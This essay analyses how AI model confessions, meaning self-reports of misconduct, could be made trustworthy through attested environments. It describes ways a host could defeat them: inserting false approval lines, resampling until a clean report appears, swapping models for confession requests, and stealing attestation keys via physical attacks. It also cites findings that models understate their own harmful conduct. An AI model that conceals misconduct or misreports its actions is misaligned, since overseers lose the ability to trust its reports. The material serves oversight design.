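Suppose the shop's agent has opened the payroll file, and the host now has to request a confession from inside an attested environment. The host can add a false line to the conversation saying that the owner approved access. The model may then honestly report that it followed its instructions. The hash of the input still matches, because the false line was part of the input.

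The owner can spot the line if she receives the whole input, but not if she receives only the hash. A safer design would keep the conversation inside the environment from the agent's first action to the confession, and make the confession request part of the measured code. The host then couldn't edit the history in between.

The host could still send the agent false results from its tools, as Dai and colleagues did when they replaced a failed test with a pass. It could also exploit an OpenAI confession's limited scope, since the confession covers only the model's last answer. After the agent has closed the payroll file, the host might ask it for the date and then request a confession about that answer alone. For an agent, the fixed request should therefore cover the whole session.

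### Running the model until the report is clean

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce an admission in one run and a clean report in the next. The payroll file stays opened, but the host can keep asking for a new confession about it. If the model admits the misconduct with probability 0.9 in each independent run, the chance of at least one clean report in $k$ runs is

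$$1 - 0.9^k.$$

| Runs | Chance of at least one clean report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |

The 41% figure is correct if every case of misconduct has the same 90% chance of admission. The model might instead always confess to nine of ten equally common kinds of misconduct and never to the tenth. Its overall admission rate would still be 90%, but the host's chance of getting a report without an admission would stay at 10% even after five runs. Real models probably fall between these extremes, and we can't tell where from an average admission rate.

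A counter exposes the extra runs. Suppose the last report the owner received was number 211. The host asks five times, gets four admissions and then a clean report, and forwards only the clean one. That report is number 216, so the owner knows that four reports are missing and can demand them. The environment has to increase the counter before it releases any text. Otherwise the host could read an admission and cut the power before the counter increased.

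The counter also has to survive a restart. If it exists only in memory, the host can restore a copy of the machine from before the first run and start again at 212. To prevent this, the environment could store the number in hardware that only counts upwards, or register each run with an outside party before starting it. An outside party would also help if the host has ten machines, each with its own counter, and reports only from the one that gave a clean answer. Alternatively, the owner could address her nonce to one machine and accept an answer only from that machine.

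Crashes can also cause confessions to go missing. If the environment keeps an encrypted copy of each confession until the owner acknowledges it, the host can usually deliver the missing one after a restart.

A host with its own copy of the weights can get around the counter. It can test different versions of the earlier conversation on an ordinary computer until it finds one where the model usually gives a clean report, then run that version in the environment, which raises the counter by only one. A fixed request and a protected conversation leave the host less to change. If the developer releases the weights only to attested environments, which keep them encrypted in memory, the host has no copy to test on.

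Encrypting each confession for the owner would also make repeated runs pointless, because the host couldn't tell which report was clean. As with alarm signals, the messages must be of equal length and sent on a fixed schedule. An honest host might need to read the confessions to repair its own system, so the owner could share them after receiving them.

### A different model behind the interface

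A confession is of little use if it comes from a different model than the one that did the work. A host may swap models just to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers replacing a large model with a smaller one, or with a *quantized* version that stores its weights less precisely and needs less memory. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The audit found that 187 research papers had used 17 of these services, and 45.83% of the access points it tested failed an identity check.

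Reputable companies also switch models. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. The company had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, but users couldn't tell when it happened. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after protests and said flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. A confession about an answer to a redirected request should name the model that gave the answer.

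Outsiders can test whether a service has swapped the model by comparing answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) scores a service's answer alongside several from a genuine copy of the model and records where it ranks. Over many questions, a genuine service's answers should land in every rank about equally often, while a substitute's will tend to cluster in certain ranks. The researchers tried the test on quantized, fine-tuned and completely replaced models. They note that fingerprinting, which looks for a model's characteristic answers, misses quantized substitutes.

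A provider can evade such tests by swapping the model for only a random subset of requests, or by recognising the test questions and answering those with the real model. Confessions make the second method easy because requests for them are easy to recognise. The host could use the real model for all ordinary work and one that admits less for confessions, and tests of ordinary answers would not detect the swap. An attested hash of the weights on both the answer and the confession would reveal it.

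### The cost, and physical attacks

Protection of this kind slows current AI processors somewhat. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured 4% to 8% less output per second on Nvidia's H100 chip, with smaller losses for larger workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported losses of 17.7% and 21.1% on two other models. Asad and Grunseid, who both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, measured losses on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with some standard setups.

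These figures cover the encrypted processing but not attestation, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. *EnclaveX* (2026) added an attestation layer to a protected H200 system and found no further slowdown in the model's output. Signing each confession should add little overhead, judging by Figuera's receipts, which took half a millisecond on a laptop. The confession itself probably adds more, because the model has to write a second text after every answer.

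The more serious problem is that the host has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the protected environments of recent Intel and AMD processors. According to SecurityWeek, someone with physical access can extract secret keys, including those that sign attestations, and use them to also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The Hacker News (2025) adds that the attack worked in some cases on fully updated machines. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Intel can't fix the weakness by updating the processor's internal code.

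A host with a stolen attestation key could sign a confession that no model wrote, with the right hashes and the next number in the sequence, and none of the checks in the table above would detect the forgery. The environment therefore protects better against an intruder or a dishonest employee working remotely than against the company that owns the building. The studies of overhead don't show how much better, and Asad and Grunseid say they tested no security property. To protect against a host with a strong motive to cheat, the machine would have to be in someone else's custody or in an enclosure that destroys its keys when opened, like some sensors used in nuclear monitoring.

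### Delivered faithfully, but false

A report that reaches the owner unaltered can still be wrong, because models are poor judges of themselves in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models, asked how they would behave, and compared the replies with their actual behaviour. The correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The models also understated their harmful conduct. They did better, at 0.22, when asked which of two situations would make them more likely to misbehave, but much of that accuracy seems to reflect knowledge of AI assistants in general.

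*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found much the same with personality questions. Models that rated themselves as wordy didn't reliably write more words. Human observers could see which models were cautious, but the models' ratings of their own caution correlated at −0.14 with the observers' judgments.

A confession is an easier task because the model can see its own answer and only has to judge that one case. The model can also draw on the internal calculations that produced the answer, though Barak and colleagues haven't yet tested how much this helps. Most missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Even an honest model may not mention a kind of misconduct that nobody thought to ask about.

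The owner needs an independent record, like the outside log in the Hearsay experiment, to find such errors. If the host's file server shows that the agent opened the payroll file but an attested confession denies it, she knows that the model's account is wrong and that the host didn't reword it. Without the attestation, she couldn't tell whether the denial came from the model or the host.

### Concerns that nobody asked for

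A confession comes only on request, so a model that finds something alarming in the middle of a task needs another way to report it. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic promises to try to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement with the company, but it does not specify who would carry the messages. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes incident reporting, by agents as well as people, among the systems that researchers should develop.

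Anthropic's guidance also discusses an agent that discovers evidence of a massive fraud by the company using it. Claude should generally raise concerns or decline to continue, and avoid drastic action on its own. But if Claude raises the concern in the conversation, the people who read it may be the ones committing the fraud.

A direct line to the developer would avoid intermediaries, but outsiders could abuse it. Anthropic warns that people may deliberately deceive Claude to trigger a harmful intervention. A competitor could send the shop an invoice with invented evidence of fraud so that the agent reports its own customer. The developer would have to check the evidence before acting, and much of it would be on the customer's or the host's machines.
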